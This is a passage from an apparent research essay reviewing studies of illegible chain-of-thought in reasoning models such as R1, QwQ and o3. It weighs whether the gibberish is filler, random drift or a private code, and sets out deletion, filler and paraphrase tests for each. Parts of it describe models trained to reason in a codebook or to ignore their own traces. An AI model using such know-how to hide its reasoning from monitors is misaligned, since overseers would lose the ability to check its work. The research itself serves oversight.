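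He also found that traces were less legible on harder questions. But when he sampled 100 responses from QwQ to each question, legibility had almost no relation to success. The correlation averaged 0.061 and was positive for some questions and negative for others. Chance would typically move a correlation from 100 samples by about 0.1 in either direction, so the mixed signs don't show that odd text helps on some questions and hurts on others.

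The last two results are compatible because one compares different questions and the other compares attempts at the same question. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 90% of the time and a hard one 30% of the time. It writes illegibly in 10% of its attempts at the easy question and 60% of its attempts at the hard one, and within each question, legibility is unrelated to correctness. If it attempts both questions equally often, 39% of the illegible traces and 72% of the legible ones end in a correct answer. The illegible traces do worse only because most of them come from the hard question.

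The near-zero correlation is also compatible with the large drop after the cut. The cut compares a full trace with an unfinished one, whereas the correlation compares illegible traces with legible ones. A garbled step could help the model as much as a plain one, and then removing it would hurt performance even if rewriting it in plain language would not. Jose concludes that the illegible text helps the model but is no better than ordinary language, which counts against the idea that it is an efficient private code.

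### What faulty hosting explains

When *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reran R1 at a different hosting company, the traces were much more readable and the answers were better. R1 was right 40.5% of the time, up from 36.6% in the original data, and wrong 28.8% of the time, down from 40.3%. On the questions where the original traces had averaged 7 or more for illegibility, the share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both companies ran R1 at the same reduced numerical precision, so precision doesn't explain the difference.

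These figures suggest that R1's gibberish helped it no more than plain reasoning would have. They don't show that the gibberish caused the wrong answers, since a faulty server could corrupt both the model's calculations and its wording.

Before the rerun, Jose had recalled that the companies returning legible traces were the ones that labelled their R1 as compressed to lower precision. Afterwards he conceded that bad setups had contaminated his results and that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its conclusions. He wrote that he should have tested R1's capability at each company before choosing one. He still thinks the QwQ results show some use of illegible reasoning and depend less on which company hosts the model, though he isn't confident of this. He adds that gibberish can be worse than plain reasoning and still better than no reasoning. Nostalgebraist agrees, but suspects that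 R1's gibberish was no better than no reasoning, though he hasn't tested this.

The grading is also a weakness. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026), which describes a researcher's trouble reproducing R1's scores, found that grader models disagreed with each other and may have penalised Chinese words that made sense in context. The researcher also gave QwQ complete traces and asked it to answer from them. Less legible traces led to more correct answers, but the advantage disappeared after controlling for length.

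### What the cut takes away

Jose's cut removes everything after the first illegible chunk, including any sound reasoning that follows. If a trace contains nonsense followed by the decisive calculation in clear English, the cut removes the calculation too, and accuracy falls even though the nonsense didn't help the model. Jose repeated the test with 500-character chunks and got similar results. Smaller chunks place the cut more precisely, but the test still removes any sound reasoning after it.

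The cut also makes QwQ answer from an unfinished trace, whereas it normally finishes its reasoning first. Letting it continue after the cut wouldn't have helped, because it often wrote at least as much reasoning again. A fair comparison would cut fully legible traces at the same point. If accuracy fell just as far, the drop would show only that QwQ does worse when it can't finish its reasoning.

Removing even meaningless text can lower accuracy. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) trained a Qwen model to write two traces, one for each of two questions, while rewarding only the second answer and penalising any discussion of the second question in the first trace. The first trace became empty talk. Deleting it lowered accuracy on the second question from 96.5% to 94.4%. Replacing it with a single random token restored accuracy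 fully, so the model needed something in that position, but the content didn't matter.

That loss was only two percentage points. Biddulph's loan-application model lost about 18 points when it had to answer without its reasoning, and he attributed that drop to unfamiliarity too. An unfamiliar input could explain part of QwQ's drop, and the loss of later reasoning could explain more of it. I don't think the 53% figure is much evidence about the illegible words themselves.

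### Filler, fresh starts and cues

Text can help a model without meaning anything, since every extra token brings another pass through the network and so more room to calculate.

Baherwani and colleagues tested this in 13 models by requiring an immediate answer, with or without a fixed filler sequence before it. The filler was the same for every problem, so it couldn't contain any information about the answer. Counting from 1 to 100 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0% on multi-step arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication. Counting didn't help Qwen3-235B on either task, but every kind of filler helped it count the variables in a piece of code.

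Extra computation doesn't fully explain the effect of filler on accuracy. Random numbers and the digits of pi lowered Qwen's multiplication accuracy when the prompt had no worked examples and raised it when there were ten. In some tests the filler helped even when the researchers prevented the model from using the question while processing the filler, so the model can't have been working on the problem during that time. The choice of filler can also matter a great deal. Lists of animals or colours reduced a larger Qwen model's multiplication accuracy from about 90% to nearly zero, because the model wrote at length instead of using the short answer format.

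These gains came from models that weren't allowed to reason, and they were small compared with the gains from ordinary reasoning. A reasoning trace of several thousand tokens already gives the model thousands of forward passes, so fifty more from repetition like "disclaim disclaim" should add much less.

Training did not turn filler into a lasting advantage either. When Baherwani and colleagues let Qwen3-235B choose its own filler during reinforcement learning on multiplication, it settled on the NATO alphabet, colours and fruits after about 30 steps. Its chance of getting at least one of eight attempts right was only about one percentage point higher than without filler. Unlike standard GRPO, the algorithm gave the filler tokens no direct credit, so the model developed these habits in an unusual way. Still, the result shows that a model can come to strongly favour particular meaningless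 words even when they do little to improve its accuracy.

A long run of nonsense might instead break up a failed line of thought. This is the context refresh on 1a3orn's list of causes. In one o3 transcript, the model repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, writes "Let's step back", and resumes its reasoning. If the loops help in this way, they should come in large blocks, and removing them should somewhat lower accuracy, or at least the chance that one of several attempts succeeds. 1a3orn also expects fewer loops in models with tools, which have other ways to break a repetitive pattern. Meta's gibberish was worst in the setting with tools, but Meta's filter targeted rare tokens rather than long loops of familiar words, so the gibberish and the loops may have different causes.

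Odd words may also act as cues. In a comment on the essay, Adele Lopez describes chanting "math math math" to herself to get into the right frame of mind, and suggests that particular tokens could do the same for a model. Jose proposes something similar, citing a finding that reinforcement learning can work better when it uses only the 20% of tokens the model is most uncertain about. These tokens often link one line of reasoning to the next, so strong training might preserve them but not the words around them. The result would look garbled but work about as well as plain text, which is roughly what Jose found in QwQ.

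Some gibberish appears to do none of these things. In *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026) describe short lapses in a small reasoning model from Zyphra. While counting parentheses, for example, the model would produce a character from an unrelated script and then carry on, mostly ignoring it. At the points they examined, the most probable next token was a sensible one, often "the", but the software had by chance picked a very unlikely one. They still found that the lapses were likely to become more common, because successful traces contained them. They used Meta's test for rare, improbable tokens to find the lapses, but judged it too imprecise for a training penalty.

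### Training that leaves the trace unused

Sometimes the model doesn't need the rest of its reasoning either. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used two measures to study this. The first, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), cuts the trace after each token and compares the model's probability of giving its final answer there, $p_k$, with its probability after the full trace, $p_T$:

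$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 before it starts reasoning and at every point after that, CIR is zero. If the probability stays at 0.1 until the last token and then jumps to 0.9, CIR is about 0.37 nats.

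The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether another model can get the answer from the trace alone. The researchers delete any explicit statement of the answer and give the trace to GPT-4o-mini twice, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. A trace can score 1 even with steps missing, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

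Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 kinds of puzzle, one at a time. CIR fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18, while SR fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. The 1.5-billion-parameter version ended with low scores on most puzzles. SR generally improved in the 7-billion-parameter version, but CIR stayed near zero on some tasks.

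They then trained the 3-billion-parameter model to answer the same puzzles without any reasoning. On puzzles where both measures had ended below 0.15, it scored about five points higher than when trained with reasoning, and on the others it scored 18 points lower. This is much stronger evidence than a cut, because the model had a whole training run to get used to answering directly.

A low CIR on its own is harder to interpret. In the example above, if the jump from 0.1 to 0.9 came a tenth of the way through the trace, CIR would be about 0.04, even though the first tenth was essential. Long traces in which the model finds the answer early and then checks it would score low.

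Some of the unused traces were readable. On matrix puzzles, they shrank to general plans in ordinary English. A Llama model ended up writing "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports the same pattern in models trained to combine several candidate solutions into one answer. Training those models with no reasoning reduced their accuracy only slightly.

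When the answer doesn't depend on the trace, any wording earns the same reward, which is ideal for random drift and leftover habits. But in those cases the model can do without reasoning, whereas Jose found the least legible text on hard questions. On the hardest MATH problems, training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Unused reasoning therefore explains drift on easy tasks better than it explains odd passages in long traces on hard ones, although those traces can still contain stretches that the model doesn't use.

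The text a model learns from before reinforcement learning also matters. On eight puzzles where CIR and SR had been close to zero, Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 64 worked explanations from o3-mini. After reinforcement learning, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65, and accuracy was higher than without the explanations. Adding either measure to the reward, without any explanations, also raised both measures with no clear loss of accuracy.

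### Comparing the tests

Deleting odd text can't separate meaning from filler, habit or a useful interruption. Other tests can, and each one has a different weakness.

| Test | If accuracy holds | If accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|
| Delete only the odd text | The trained model doesn't need it | The text carried content, gave room to calculate, broke a rut or served as a cue, or the gap itself confused the model |
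| Replace it with neutral filler of equal length | Its meaning was idle, though its length or presence may have helped | Its content mattered, or the model reacts badly to the new filler |
| Paraphrase it into plain English | The exact wording wasn't needed | The wording mattered, or the paraphrase lost or changed the meaning |
| Ban odd wording throughout training | Training can find a plain way to do equally well | The wording helped, or the ban disrupted learning |

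Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, checked versions of the first three tests on 7-billion-parameter models trained to have known faults. One model reasoned in a codebook, one wrote about an unrelated task before answering, and one justified an answer it had already been given. For each, they removed the whole trace, replaced it with an equally long trace about something else, or had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase it. Paraphrasing identified the codebook model, irrelevant text identified the model that ignored what it wrote, and removal identified the one that already had the answer. On one task, though, the effect of paraphrasing the codebook traces faded as training continued.

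Their scores need care. If $p$ is the probability of the original answer after the original trace and $p'$ its probability after the edit, the score for removal is

$$\frac{\ln p-\ln p'}{-(\ln p+\ln p')}$$

A fall from 0.9 to 0.1 scores 0.91. But a fall from 0.999 to 0.99 scores 0.82, even though the model would still give the same answer almost every time. Accuracy is a safer measure when the model is already very confident. Liu and colleagues also warn that removing a trace or replacing it with irrelevant text may disturb some model families more than others, because of how their developers trained them.

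Deletion, filler and paraphrase tests are more informative together. If deleting a passage lowers accuracy and neutral filler restores it, the passage was giving the model more computation or acting as a cue. If filler doesn't restore accuracy but a plain paraphrase does, the passage carried content that ordinary words can carry just as well, as expected under random drift. Under directed compression, a paraphrase can also restore accuracy, but it should need more tokens. If the passage was in a private code, a paraphrase would fail unless the paraphraser had learned the code.

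The strangest text is hard to paraphrase for the same reason. Jose asked a Claude model to explain one illegible passage and got only the reply that it was confused. A strong paraphraser may also repair the argument or solve the problem itself, in which case accuracy would not fall even if the original passage was useless.

A ban during training avoids the problem of unfamiliar input, because the model never learns to depend on the odd wording. But as with DeepSeek's language reward, the extra rule can itself lower accuracy. One remedy is to compare two training runs from the same starting model. The first rejects every response that contains odd wording, and the second rejects equally many plain responses with the same mix of right and wrong answers. The difference in accuracy would be a fairer estimate of what the odd wording contributes.

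Results may differ between models without contradicting each other. A commenter on the SPAR team's post suggests that one model might write gibberish and ignore it, another might use it for something plain text could do instead, and a third might lose accuracy without it. All three could come from the same process if models gradually learn to use gibberish that first appeared by accident.

Biddulph proposes testing a model that somebody else has already trained by removing the illegible tokens from its traces, or replacing them with dots, and fine-tuning it on the edited traces with the original answers. If the text meant nothing, the model should learn to do without it and perform about as well as before. Another commenter on Jose's post gave 90% odds that such retraining would lower the performance of any model in the study by no more than 3%. Jose expected a larger loss for models whose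 traces are as illegible as o3's, because the useful words are hard to pick out from the rest. He had wanted to run a similar experiment with paraphrased traces but never got around to it.
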